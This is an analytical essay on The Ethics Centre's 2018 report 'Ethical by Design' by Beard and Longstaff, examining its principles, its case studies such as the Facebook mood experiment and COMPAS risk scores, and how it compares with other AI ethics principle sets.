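# The Ethics Centre's "Ethical by Design: Principles for Good Technology" (2018)

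## Where the report came from and how it reasons about technology

*Ethical by Design: Principles for Good Technology* is a report by the philosophers Matthew Beard and Simon Longstaff on how to tell whether a technology is ethically acceptable. The Ethics Centre, a not-for-profit organisation in Sydney, published it in September 2018. The report offers designers seven principles and a governing one, "Ought before can", which means that they should ask whether to build something before asking whether they can. Its back page cites it as *Ethical Principles for Technology*. In May 2026 the Centre followed it with an edition for artificial intelligence, *Ethical By Design: Good Technology Principles for AI*.

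Beard's background is in applied and military ethics, and he had advised the Australian Army on the ethics of military technology. Longstaff, who has a doctorate in philosophy from Cambridge, became the Centre's first executive director in 1991. Their report appeared about six months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy turned out to have obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. They use the scandal as an example of a company, Facebook, failing to foresee what others would do with its platform.

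"Ethical by Design" is for designers of any technology, and its examples range from algorithms and synthetic biology to wheelbarrows and weapons. It focuses mainly on everyday design work, where the stakes are hard to see. It points out that the scientists of the Manhattan Project knew they faced a moral choice, whereas many design teams never notice that they are making one.

### Premise and method

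Beard and Longstaff start by assuming that human beings matter in a special way and deserve care and respect "no matter the cost". They admit that philosophers disagree about why, and that some people think this belief is mere vanity. They look for principles that people with different moral outlooks could share.

Their method is reflective equilibrium, a term best known from the political philosopher John Rawls. A person compares their judgements about particular cases with their general principles, and adjusts both until they fit together. Beard and Longstaff apply the idea to six ethical theories:

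- consequentialism: only the outcomes of an act matter
- deontology: some duties hold whatever the outcome
- teleology: the right way to treat or use a thing depends on its ultimate purpose
- virtue ethics: people should choose with an eye to the character their choices form
- existentialism: people are radically free, and so responsible for what they do
- contractualism: power is legitimate only with the consent of those who live under it, a test the authors extend to companies

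*Ethical by Design* argues that a designer who ignores any of these six theories is likely to have a blind spot. That is a good reason to consult all six, but it does not settle what to do when they conflict. The paper gives the example of a pure deontologist, who would refuse to sacrifice one innocent person to save the world. A consequentialist would make the sacrifice, and the chapter on theory does not resolve the disagreement. The paper resolves it only in its principles, which do not let a good outcome excuse a breach of any other principle. It does not show how it reached this answer, and it never reconsiders its starting premise, as a full reflective equilibrium would require. It therefore does not establish its claim that every reasonable person should be comfortable with the conclusions.

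### Three questions about an artefact

Beard and Longstaff define a technological artefact as something that people make and use and that serves some goal. Somebody is responsible for it because somebody made it, and its effects matter as well as its aim because people use it to act on the world. From this they derive two questions, one about goals and one about means. They add a third, about unintended effects, in response to recent controversies.

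Slave collars had an indefensible goal. They stopped enslaved people from moving through forest or lying down to rest, and no improvement in the design could have made that acceptable. Surveillance technology may have a defensible goal, public safety, and still use unacceptable means if it invades privacy on a large scale. The question about unintended effects covers cases like Cambridge Analytica, where the trouble came from uses that the designers say they did not predict. "Ethical by Design" asks for designs that either pre-empt such uses or have a built-in way to respond to them.

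Beard and Longstaff try the questions out on a 2014 study by Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, "Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks". The researchers adjusted Facebook's news feed algorithm so that some users saw more cheerful posts and others saw more gloomy ones. Beard and Longstaff say the study found that a manipulated feed could influence a user's mood.

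"Ethical by Design" faults the study's goal, means and unintended effects, though its case is not equally good on each. It calls the goal, "understanding (and effecting) emotional contagion", questionable because most societies prize individual self-determination. But understanding how moods spread is an ordinary aim for a psychologist. Changing people's moods without asking them does conflict with self-determination, but that is a fault in the means. The case against the means is strong. The researchers exposed people to negative material without screening for mental health problems, offered no support, and did not debrief them afterwards, though debriefing is standard practice in research on human subjects. The unintended effects are only possibilities. The paper says they could have ranged from self-harm and suicide to the use of the same technique for unjust ends, and it cites no evidence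 that any of this happened. Possibilities may be enough for a test that designers must apply in advance.

### Techno-logic

The three questions can show what is wrong with the algorithm, but not why intelligent people built it. Beard and Longstaff explain that with "techno-logic", their name for a way of thinking that treats the world as something to measure, control and use. They take the idea from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Jacques Ellul, and credit it with benefits including higher living standards for millions of people. But they worry that people also apply it to things they should not reduce to their usefulness, especially other people.

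Applying the idea of techno-logic to the Facebook study raises further questions about the company. Did its notion of excellence stop at efficiency and control? Did many people build the system, with few of them knowing what it was for? Did this way of thinking hide the ethical side of the decision from the people who made it? A team could usefully ask these questions before a launch as well as after a failure. *Ethical by Design* does not answer them or offer evidence about how Facebook made its decisions, so techno-logic remains a hypothesis about the case.

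"Ethical by Design" also overstates how much techno-logic limits people's thinking. It says techno-logic leaves people able to imagine only technological solutions, and that escape is "almost impossible" for anyone who has accepted it. Yet the report's own recommendations include sensible instruments of measurement and control, such as metrics for harm and ledgers that record an artefact's history.

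### Four myths

Beard and Longstaff next reject four beliefs that give designers a reason to leave ethics out of their work: that technology is value-neutral, that artefacts are to blame when things go wrong, that nobody can halt technological progress, and that ethical questions can wait.

"Ethical by Design" uses the slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people" as its example of value-neutrality. It replies that a gun changes how its holder experiences the world, because other people now appear as potential targets. It overstates this by adding that the holder has only two options left, shooting or not shooting, since someone with a gun can still talk or walk away. The argument needs only the more modest claim that a gun makes killing much easier and that whoever designs one accepts that killing is sometimes permissible.

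An artefact such as a gun can cause harm without being to blame for it. Moral responsibility requires the ability to have acted otherwise, and according to *Ethical by Design*, no existing technology has that ability. Blaming the machine lets its makers avoid responsibility, as does dividing the work among small teams that each assume someone else is looking after the ethics. The report leaves it as "an open question" how much responsibility each technologist bears.

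Some developers do make such arguments. Coraline Ada Ehmke's *Four Reasons Not to Care About Ethics in Open Source* summarises a 2022 study by the researcher David Widder of people who build open-source software for deepfakes, fabricated media that imitate real people. Their justifications included the claims that technology is just a hammer and that its development is inevitable.

#### "Someone else will build it"

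Beard and Longstaff respond to two versions of the claim that technology is inevitable. The first is that innovation cannot be held back at all. They answer that any future technology will result from a series of human choices, and that people could choose differently at each point. The second, more practical version is a designer's argument that someone is going to build the thing and profit from it, so it may as well be the designer. Beard and Longstaff reply that their loved ones will certainly die one day, but that would not justify killing them for pay.

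The analogy doesn't address the designer's excuse, which is that the same product will arrive at about the same time whoever builds it. Killing a relative, by contrast, takes away years that the person would otherwise have had.

One better reply is to check the facts. *'But it will happen anyway'* (2009), a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, treats the idea that technology advances whatever moralists think as an empirical claim, and disputes it. The philosopher Jonathan Glover gave another reply in a 1975 essay, which Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2021) summarise. One case is a scientist who takes a job in a chemical weapons laboratory because someone else would take it otherwise. Glover, arguing as a consequentialist, accepts that an act which truly makes no difference is not wrong, but says such acts are rarer than they look because one person's choice can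 set off a spiral of further effects. Refusing the job might, for instance, make it easier for the next candidate to refuse.

Deontologists and virtue ethicists answer more briefly that another person's willingness to do wrong doesn't justify doing it yourself. Beard and Longstaff had both theories available but used neither here. They also don't consider the most awkward form of the excuse, in which a careful designer takes the job because the likely replacement would be careless.

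#### Free will and cheating

Beard and Longstaff also claim that believing in inevitability may make people behave worse. Their main evidence is a 2008 paper by the psychologists Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler. In its first experiment, 30 people read either a passage arguing that free will is an illusion or a neutral passage, and then did mental arithmetic for money. They were told that a computer glitch would show each answer unless they pressed the space bar. Those who read the passage against free will cheated more. A second experiment, with about 120 people in five groups, had a similar result.

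Other psychologists have since failed to find the effect, some of them before the report came out. A 2015 replication attempt found no link between the passage and cheating. In June 2018, Crone and Levy's *Are Free Will Believers Nicer People?* reported four studies, with 921 participants in all, that found no association between belief in free will and moral behaviour.

Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues carried out the closest re-examination, running five studies for *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (2020). In the first three they could not lower people's belief in free will at all. In the last two, with far larger samples, they lowered it slightly. The final study had 982 participants, who marked their own answers to a 15-question test and so could cheat safely. Those who had read statements against free will claimed 9.88 correct answers on average, compared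 with 10.11 in the control group, so if anything they cheated less. *Many Labs 5* (2020) repeated the first experiment with 621 people and also found no difference in cheating. In *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* (2022), Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, including Schooler, pooled 145 experiments and concluded that material against free will does shift people's beliefs, but they found no evidence that it changes their behaviour.

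The claim about cheating should therefore be cut. It has little to do with the subject, since a person can think a technology is inevitable and still believe in free will. The argument that people choose what to build does not depend on the claim about cheating.

#### Pinker's case against delay

*Ethical by Design* disputes the belief that ethics can wait by arguing against the psychologist Steven Pinker, who told bioethicists to "get out of the way" of research in a 2015 newspaper article, *The moral imperative for bioethics*. Pinker wrote that in 2010 humanity lost 2.5 billion years of life to early death and disability from disease, about a third of all potential life and flourishing. He credited research with helping to reduce this burden, which had fallen by 35 per cent per person over two decades, adjusted for age. He argued that even a one-year delay to an effective treatment could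 therefore mean death or suffering for millions.

Pinker argues that pausing to consider the long term would achieve little, because nobody can predict technology more than a few years ahead. People once condemned vaccination, anaesthesia and in-vitro fertilisation as the road to hell, and all three turned out to be blessings. He adds that patients and research subjects already have ample safeguards, and that researchers can deal with foreseeable harms as they arise. In *Pinker on the moral imperative for bioethics*, the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch (2015) applied this argument to policy, suggesting a change of default so that society welcomes new science unless it has strong reason to worry.

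Beard and Longstaff concede that delaying a technology has ethical drawbacks, but they argue that Pinker understates the risk of adding ethics afterwards. In their view, a technology's absence is one of the best protections against its misuse, and nobody can restore that protection once the technology exists. Designers therefore risk either releasing something bad or holding back something good, and Beard and Longstaff conclude that designers need to work out how to balance these risks before they have to decide.

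The reply is sound for things that spread or copy themselves, such as an engineered virus or a published technique. It is weaker against Pinker's own examples, since a regulator can withdraw a drug. It also leaves the argument about prediction unanswered, which matters here because, under one of the eight principles, designers should anticipate all possible uses. Beard had addressed that argument in 2015, in The Conversation's *Bioethics is a moral imperative*, where he replied that bioethicists mostly work within the few years that Pinker thinks predictable. The article also says that Pinker "wants all oversight removed", which is wrong, given what Pinker wrote about safeguards. Russell Blackford, a philosopher who works in bioethics, read Pinker more accurately. In The Conversation's *Locking horns over bioethics*, he agreed that the rules had swung too far towards constraining research,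 and noted that settling the matter would take a detailed study of which research they had hindered, which neither side produced.

### Purpose and affordances

Designers who must think ahead need some account of how things get their uses. "Ethical by Design" treats purpose as a process with three stages, rather than taking the usual view that the designer decides it. On the usual view, a bench is for sitting, and anyone who sleeps on it is misusing it. Beard and Longstaff think this view leads designers to overlook harmful uses and to shut out harmless ones, as when councils fit benches with barriers against homeless people.

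At the proposal stage, designers choose a problem and build their intentions into the artefact as features. At the mediation stage, a user encounters those features and works out what they make possible. At the purposing stage, the user decides what to do and does it. The user may do what the designer intended or may repurpose the artefact, using it in a way the designer did not intend.

The features that steer this choice are called affordances. Beard and Longstaff borrow a scheme from the scholars Jenny Davis and James Chouinard, who distinguish six ways in which an object can bear on a person's action. The report illustrates each with a different object, among them a doorbell and a cash machine, but a park bench can serve for all six:

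- Request: the bench faces a lake, which recommends sitting that way round, though a person could also straddle it.
- Demand: nobody can use it as a seat without lowering themselves to its height.
- Encouragement: a sloped backrest favours leaning back over perching on the edge.
- Discouragement: a low armrest in the middle makes lying down awkward.
- Refusal: high dividers between the seats make lying down impossible.
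- Allowance: the bench is indifferent to whether the sitter reads or eats lunch.

The scheme draws attention to small design decisions. A designer who adds an armrest to a park bench has taken a position on who may sleep in the park, even if nobody on the team described it that way. Users can also resist a design's constraints. Ethical by Design notes that a locked door only discourages a person who can pick locks, rather than refusing them entry.

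"Ethical by Design" goes too far when it concludes that purpose is independent of the designer's intention. It also describes affordances as "a manifestation of the designers' intentions". The two claims are consistent only if intention counts to the extent that the designer has built it into the object, which is how the paper explains it a few lines later.

### The burden of proof

Beard and Longstaff do not tell designers which features to build. A fixed set of rules, they argue, would produce a culture of compliance, and engineers know better than ethicists what an off-switch for a piece of synthetic biology would look like. In exchange for this freedom, designers carry the "burden of proof". They must show by what means their design gives effect to each principle, which is the reverse of the default that Fernandez Lynch proposed. The demonstration has to be:

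- understandable to a reasonable, independent and informed person
- assurable, meaning that a third party can check it
- accessible to anyone with an interest in the artefact's use and effects
- complete, covering every relevant principle

For the Facebook study, this would have meant explaining how the experiment respected its participants' freedom, in an account that ordinary users could find and follow and outsiders could verify. It is hard to imagine what that account would have contained.

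Where a principle seems not to apply, or a solution is not feasible, designers must answer the question "if not, why not, and what else?" by giving their reasons and evidence of what they did instead. This softens an otherwise severe standard, under which one feature that breaches the principles is enough to make a whole artefact ethically unsatisfactory. "Ethical by Design" does not specify how good the reasons have to be.

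*Ethical by Design* also outlines a system of assurance for its principles. Designers would submit evidence that a new technology meets the ethical requirements, an independent third party would check it, and the product would then go to market carrying a mark. The report says only that it "should be possible" to develop such a system. It does not name a body to do the checking or say who would pay for it, and it leaves governments and others to decide which principles, if any, the law should make compulsory.

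## The eight principles and what they ask of designers

Beard and Longstaff number their principles from PR00 to PR07. Each except the governing principle comes with rules of thumb, questions for the design team, suggested solutions and a case study of a technology as it stood in 2018.

The governing principle, "Ought before can", holds that no technology is useful or original enough to justify ignoring an ethical concern. Beard and Longstaff illustrate it with *Jurassic Park*, whose scientists bring back dinosaurs without stopping to think whether they should. In practice, this means a design team has to be able to abandon a project, and the reasons for doing so have to come from the other seven principles.

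### Non-instrumentalism

Non-instrumentalism forbids designs that treat people merely as parts of a machine. It draws on Immanuel Kant's distinction between things with a price, which people can exchange, and things with dignity, which nothing can replace. Beard and Longstaff extend the principle to ecosystems, some animals, political communities and great works of art. One of their examples is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which has the same rights as a human being. They think a dam that used such a river as a tool could be unethical.

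The hardest rule to follow is "People aren't parts". The principle forbids treating people *merely* as parts, but the rule goes further and excludes anything of intrinsic value from being part of a technology at all. A navigation app that uses its drivers' phones to locate traffic would break the rule, even though the drivers benefit.

The case study is reCAPTCHA, which Google bought in 2009 and which websites use to tell people from software. Users retyped hard-to-read words or picked out pictures of lions, and most didn't know that their answers were training AI. Beard and Longstaff suggest telling users and letting them opt out, which implies that people may be part of the machine if they know about it and agree. They also think a newer version may be better because users only had to tick a box. But that version apparently judged users by their mouse movements, browsing history and IP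 address, so it may have replaced unpaid work with surveillance, a problem that Beard and Longstaff notice but don't pursue.

### Self-determination

The principle of self-determination requires designers to maximise the freedom of everyone their design affects, including people who never chose to use it. Its most demanding rule is "non-user immunity", under which people should be able to choose which technologies shape their lives, and how much. Taken literally, this rule would make cars unethical, since nobody in a modern city can opt out of traffic. Beard and Longstaff raise one possible exception, a lethal epidemic, but only as a question.

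Beard and Longstaff are more flexible about nudges, which are design choices that deliberately steer a decision. Nudges work on the non-rational side of people, but every design frames choices somehow, so a ban would be impractical. They accept nudges that counteract biases, encourage virtues such as generosity, or help users stick to their own "plan of life". The nudge should benefit the person it steers rather than the company, which makes commercial nudges hard to defend. Allowing nudges towards virtue fits poorly with a principle about freedom, because it lets designers decide what a better person would do. Nudges that help users reach goals they have chosen are easier to justify.

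Pokémon GO, a 2016 phone game in which players look for virtual creatures in real places, broke both sets of rules. Its designers used landmarks and private property without asking permission, and the crowds disrupted traffic, businesses and religious services. Owners could opt out, but had to supply proof of ownership, photographs and map coordinates. Beard and Longstaff would have required the designers to ask first. In *The new rules of ethical design in tech*, Beard (2019) added that a poison-gas creature had appeared in the Holocaust Museum in Washington. Asking first would have protected the owners, but not the neighbours who had to put up with the crowds.

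The game also rewarded walking, an apparent nudge towards health, but counted steps only while the app was open. This made it harder for players to walk quickly or safely and kept them looking at the app. Beard and Longstaff point out that a nudge in the players' interests would have kept counting steps with the screen locked.

### Responsibility

The responsibility principle tells designers to "anticipate and design for all possible uses". Beard and Longstaff don't make designers answer for everything that follows, however. They divide responsibility like this:

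- Designers answer for the intended purpose, the values they build in, their nudges and affordances (the features that invite or resist particular uses), and how easily others can repurpose the design.
- Users answer for how they respond to those features, for knowingly pursuing a wrongful purpose, for how they repurpose the thing, and for its effects on their own lives.
- Both answer for products that users demand and designers agree to supply, and for harm to non-users that the users know about.

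A designer isn't to blame, for instance, if someone misses a job interview because they were playing a compelling video game. The exception is a game that steers its players subconsciously, and this could include many compelling games.

The most demanding rule is "transparent provenance". Every device should have a complete and indestructible history, including the identity of everyone who designed, made, serviced or owned it, and any current user should be able to read it. This would help trace faults, but it would also let the buyer of a second-hand phone see who had owned it before. The report doesn't discuss the privacy of previous owners.

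The case study is autonomous weapons. In 2018 their supporters argued that they might reduce deaths among soldiers, and among civilians too if machines made better decisions. Critics feared an "accountability gap", in which nobody is clearly responsible for a wrongful killing. The threefold division doesn't close this gap, because if a weapon selects its own target, neither the designer nor the commander who deployed it chose that target.

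Beard and Longstaff mention two solutions. One is to keep a human in charge of the final decision to kill, as with the armed drones of the time. The other is to apply the governing principle and not build the weapons. Keeping a human in charge makes it clear who is accountable, but it doesn't address another worry they raise, taken from Albert Camus, that killing is unjustifiable unless the killer is also willing to die. A drone pilot far from the battlefield doesn't risk death.

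### Net benefit

The principle of net benefit requires a technology to do more good than harm, and requires its designers to reduce the harm even if that somewhat reduces the good. Good and harm here cover wellbeing, freedom, moral character, the common good, wonder and hope, basic needs, human rights and dignity, and the environment. The strictest rule is that the ends don't justify the means, so nobody should design a technology that fails any of the other principles, however much good it would do.

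For harms that designers can't avoid, Beard and Longstaff use the doctrine of double effect, an old philosophical test for acts with both good and bad results. The harm may be acceptable if:

- the designers intend only the good outcomes
- the good outweighs the harm
- the harm is not the means of achieving the good
- the means are not wrong in themselves
- the designers have reduced the harm as far as they can without undermining the good

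In the 2001 case study, Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine to control mice accidentally made a mouse virus much deadlier. The worry was that somebody might apply the finding to a human disease. The double-effect test is of little use for judging the experiment, because it weighs harms that people foresee and the result was a surprise. It is better suited to the later decision about whether to publish. The researchers would intend only to share knowledge, and misuse would not be their means of sharing it. Whether publication was justified would then depend on how likely misuse was and how far they could reduce the risk.

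Beard and Longstaff ask how likely the harms were but give no estimate. They discuss publishing such research without its methods, but note that other scientists would then struggle to check it. They also suggest experimenting only with viruses that can't replicate, and releasing nothing until an antidote is at least possible. These precautions are sensible and don't depend on predicting the particular accident.

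### Fairness

Fairness means treating like cases alike and different cases differently. Designers have to justify any difference in how a technology treats groups of people, and give users an impartial way to complain. Beard and Longstaff's most far-reaching rule is that those who benefit from a technology must bear its risks. The rule addresses moral hazard, where one party takes a risk and another suffers the consequences. The technology in their case study would struggle to meet it, because when a court uses a risk score to decide whom to detain, the public gets any gain in safety, while the defendant is harmed by a mistake.

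That technology is COMPAS, software from Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a University of New Mexico study, reports that hundreds of American jurisdictions still use it.

Beard and Longstaff describe racial disparities among offenders applying for parole, but the best-known evidence comes from an earlier stage of the process. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) examined risk scores in Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.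 Yet defendants rated medium or high risk reoffended at roughly the same rate in both groups, 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

#### Why no score can satisfy both standards

Beard and Longstaff say that COMPAS met one standard of fairness, failed another, and could not have met both. They call the standards equal accuracy and equal severity of error, but these terms are too imprecise. The conflict is between equal predictive value and equal error rates. Predictive value is the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend. The error rates are the share of non-reoffenders the tool flags and the share of reoffenders it misses. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot give both groups the same predictive value and the same error rates.

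Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, the tool flags 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders it wrongly flags | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, but a non-reoffender in group A is more than twice as likely to get one. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the equation behind this:

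FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's reoffending rate, PPV is the positive predictive value, FPR is the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged, and FNR is the share of reoffenders missed. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their FPRs must differ. In the Broward data, p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

Equalising the error rates creates a different disparity. If the tool flags 60% of reoffenders and 40% of non-reoffenders in both groups, a flag is right 60% of the time in group A and 39% of the time in group B. The tool's overall accuracy is 60% in both groups. Equal accuracy in the everyday sense is therefore compatible with equal error rates, so the report's wording is wrong as well as vague.

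Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. The only exceptions are perfect prediction and groups with equal recorded rates. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, so replacing the software with a judge's estimates doesn't avoid the conflict. Removing data that correlates strongly with race, one of the solutions Beard and Longstaff suggest, might make a tool fairer in other ways, but it doesn't avoid the conflict either.

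#### Which cases are alike?

Designers can still choose which standard to give up. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false-positive rate for black defendants to the white rate, while keeping predictive value equal, would mean missing about 70% of black reoffenders. She thought it might sometimes be better to let predictive value differ, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that, for groups with rates of 50% and 30%, separate thresholds can equalise the error rates but no common threshold does. With separate thresholds, however, two people with the same score can get different labels because of their race.

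"Treat like cases alike" doesn't settle whether a risk score is fair, because two defendants may be alike in having the same score or in not going on to reoffend. Kleinberg and colleagues explain the appeal of each view. If the same score means different things for different groups, a judge has a reason to treat those groups differently. If non-reoffenders in one group get higher scores than those in another, they have done nothing to deserve it. Beard and Longstaff don't choose between the two views. Their practical proposals are more helpful. They suggest testing the outputs for skewed results, allowing independent audits even of proprietary systems, and giving judges a statement of the tool's limitations, as Wisconsin's Supreme Court recommended.

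Better predictions can reduce the conflict. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows that, for scores that match actual outcomes across the whole population, a weighted sum of the different kinds of unfairness equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a gap between the groups. That gap is 21 points in the example above, where group A makes up 62.5% of reoffenders and about 42% of everyone else. An adjustment that leaves the error unchanged can only trade one kind of unfairness for another, while a more accurate score reduces the total. But the total is a net figure, so two injustices in opposite directions can cancel out in the sum even though both remain.

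Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, found that when people respond to incentives, an institution could satisfy both standards by adjusting its penalties until both groups offended at the same rate. But the same classification might then carry a heavier penalty for one group, which would not be treating like cases alike.

All the Broward figures count new arrests rather than new crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, both the measured reoffending rates and the error rates are misleading.

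#### Are people any better?

Beard and Longstaff accept that an imperfect algorithm might improve on inconsistent human sentencing. They add that, according to one study, people predicted reoffending slightly better than COMPAS did. In that study, *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid claimed only that COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no expertise. Their participants averaged 62% accuracy, while COMPAS achieved 65%.

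Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with similar results, but found that algorithms did better than people in three other datasets. In one of these, on violent reoffending, COMPAS was right 89% of the time. People were right 83% of the time if they learned after each guess whether it was correct, and 60% if they didn't. Only 11% of the defendants were rearrested for violence, so predicting that nobody would be is also right 89% of the time. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study disputed the new findings. Even so, the case for the algorithm's accuracy is somewhat better than the report suggests.

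### Accessibility

Under the accessibility principle, designers should include the most vulnerable user and stop dismissing people as "edge cases". They should also test thoroughly before release and publish the ethical reasoning behind a product. The most demanding rule is "close the gap", which requires a technology's makers to take active steps, as far as is reasonably possible, to make it usable by people who can't currently use it.

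By 2014 the French company Carmat had implanted an artificial heart in a 76-year-old man, who died after the device short-circuited. Because of its size, the heart reportedly fit 86% of men but only 20% of women, and Carmat said that year that it wasn't working on a smaller one. Beard and Longstaff suggest continued research into smaller hearts, and say the company could have asked for a smaller size in the original design brief. They also credit Carmat for being candid about costs and practical limits.

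"Ethical by Design" gives an odd account of who may be excluded. It allows intellectual property rights, but not makers' design choices, to override a person's claim to a technology. A patent could then be a good reason for a patient to go without an artificial heart, while the heart's size could not.

### Purpose

Under the last principle, purpose, a design is a promise to solve a real problem, and designers should be honest about what the product can do. "Ethical by Design" holds that a technology is unjustifiable if it aims only to be neutral and offers nothing to the common good, or if it can't work reasonably well without breaching another principle. In the second case, designers may still build test models while they try to improve it.

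The case study is lighter. In 2018 online shoppers found swimwear with labels warning that it shouldn't be worn in water or might turn transparent when wet. Some fashion brands said the garments were "poolside attire". Beard and Longstaff recommend advertising the garments more clearly or making ones that people can also swim in.

### Where the principles conflict

The principle of net benefit lets designers trade off goods against harms, which seems to clash with the rule that one failing feature is enough to reject a whole artefact. Beard and Longstaff reconcile the two by allowing trade-offs only if the technology also satisfies every other principle. That works where a principle sets a clear limit, such as the ban on manipulation. But freedom and dignity are also on the list of benefits to weigh. "Ethical by Design" doesn't explain how designers can trade some freedom for another benefit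 under net benefit when they must maximise freedom under self-determination.

The strict standard also gives results that Beard and Longstaff don't seem to want. The Carmat heart excluded most women, so on a strict reading nobody should have made it, which would have helped no women and deprived some men. They instead propose that the company keep working on a smaller version. This is the better verdict, but it relies on their allowance for designers who can explain why they fell short and what else they did. The difficulty is worse with risk scores, because if fairness requires both equal predictive value and equal error rates, no imperfect score can pass when reoffending rates differ between groups.

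A year later, Beard advised teams to ask whether they had made trade-offs between competing values "in the right way". He gave privacy and customisation as an example but offered no test for the right way. The 2018 report has a partial test, a hierarchy in which designers may never sacrifice something of intrinsic value for something merely useful. It doesn't help when both sides have intrinsic value, as with the Whanganui River and people who need electricity from a dam on it.

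"Maximise the freedom of those affected" also conflicts with a rule under non-instrumentalism, "promote dignity", which permits designs that partly limit people's liberty. Here Beard and Longstaff do resolve the conflict, by putting dignity first. Their example is a website on which people could sell themselves into slavery. That is an easy case, because the choice would destroy the freedom that the principle protects. The designer of a gambling app or a dating show can't learn from it which choices are too undignified to allow, or who should decide.

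The demand to design for "all possible uses" has exceptions. Beard and Longstaff excuse designers for unforeseeable uses. They also excuse foreseeable abuses that designers can't prevent, such as murder with a hammer, if the benefits outweigh the harm, the designers don't intend it and they have taken all reasonable precautions. In effect the duty covers foreseeable uses. But Beard and Longstaff also say it is "entirely possible" to predict how people will use a design, given enough time, which would leave almost nothing unforeseeable. They give no test for deciding whether a designer should have foreseen a use. The rule on updates and recalls is more helpful, since it obliges designers to fix unexpected harms quickly whether or not anyone was to blame.

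Beard and Longstaff suggest finding those harms by tracking how people repurpose a product. This can mean watching the users whose freedom the designer is supposed to maximise. The report's answer is that users should own and control the data they produce. But if users refuse to be tracked, the designer may not find out about a harmful use until somebody complains.

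## How it compares with other AI ethics principles of 2017 to 2019

*Ethical by Design* came out while many organisations were writing principles for AI. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) cites a count by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena of at least 84 initiatives that had published such principles. He also cites a 2018 paper by Floridi and colleagues, which found that many sets of principles had converged on something close to the four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice.

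About half of Beard and Longstaff's principles fit that pattern. Self-determination corresponds to autonomy, net benefit covers both doing good and avoiding harm, and fairness and accessibility are matters of justice. Non-instrumentalism is less common, but Beard and Longstaff credit a variant of it to an ethics commission of Germany's transport ministry, which reported on automated driving in June 2017.

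In Australia, Clarke's *Principles for AI* (2019) collected 22 sets of AI principles issued up to April 2019, but *Ethical by Design* is not among them. He kept a separate collection of eight sets about information technology in general, so the omission doesn't show that he overlooked the report.

### Six other lists

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* came out of a conference of AI researchers in January 2017. According to New Atlas' *Move over Asimov*, a principle made the final list only if 90 per cent of the scientists agreed to it. Google published its own principles in June 2018, days after confirming that it would not renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not say how Google would be accountable for keeping to its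 principles.

The *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) followed that December. Mila's *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes more than a year of research and consultation with citizens, experts, officials and industry.

Governments and international bodies published their principles in 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) came from an expert group, which received more than 500 comments on its draft. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its principles in May, and Australia published eight in November. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Examples of international principles* lists the headings of all three.

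| Principle set | Scope and addressees | Principles | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethical by Design* (September 2018) | All technology; designers and developers | One governing principle and seven others | None yet; proposes outside checks |
| Asilomar principles (2017) | AI, including superintelligence; researchers, developers and policymakers | 23, on research, ethics and longer-term issues | None; people can sign in support |
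| Google's principles (June 2018) | Google's own AI; its staff | Seven objectives and four kinds of AI it would not pursue | Left to the company |
| Montréal Declaration (December 2018) | AI; any person or organisation, and politicians | Ten: well-being, autonomy, privacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, diversity, prudence, responsibility, sustainability | None |
| EU guidelines (April 2019) | AI; mainly developers and deployers | Seven: human oversight, robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, well-being, accountability | Not binding; includes an assessment list |
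| OECD principles (May 2019) | AI; policymakers, and those who build or run it | Five: inclusive growth, human rights and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, accountability | Not binding |
| Australia's principles (November 2019) | AI; businesses and governments | Eight: well-being, human-centred values, fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency, contestability, accountability | Voluntary |

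Beard and Longstaff expect wide agreement because they drew on six ethical theories. They invite readers to email them with objections but describe no public consultation. The organisers in Montréal, by contrast, expected public deliberation to make their proposals more legitimate. Ethical theory can help people find considerations that a group of AI scientists would miss, but it can't show whether the people affected by a technology accept the resulting principles.

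### Whether to build at all

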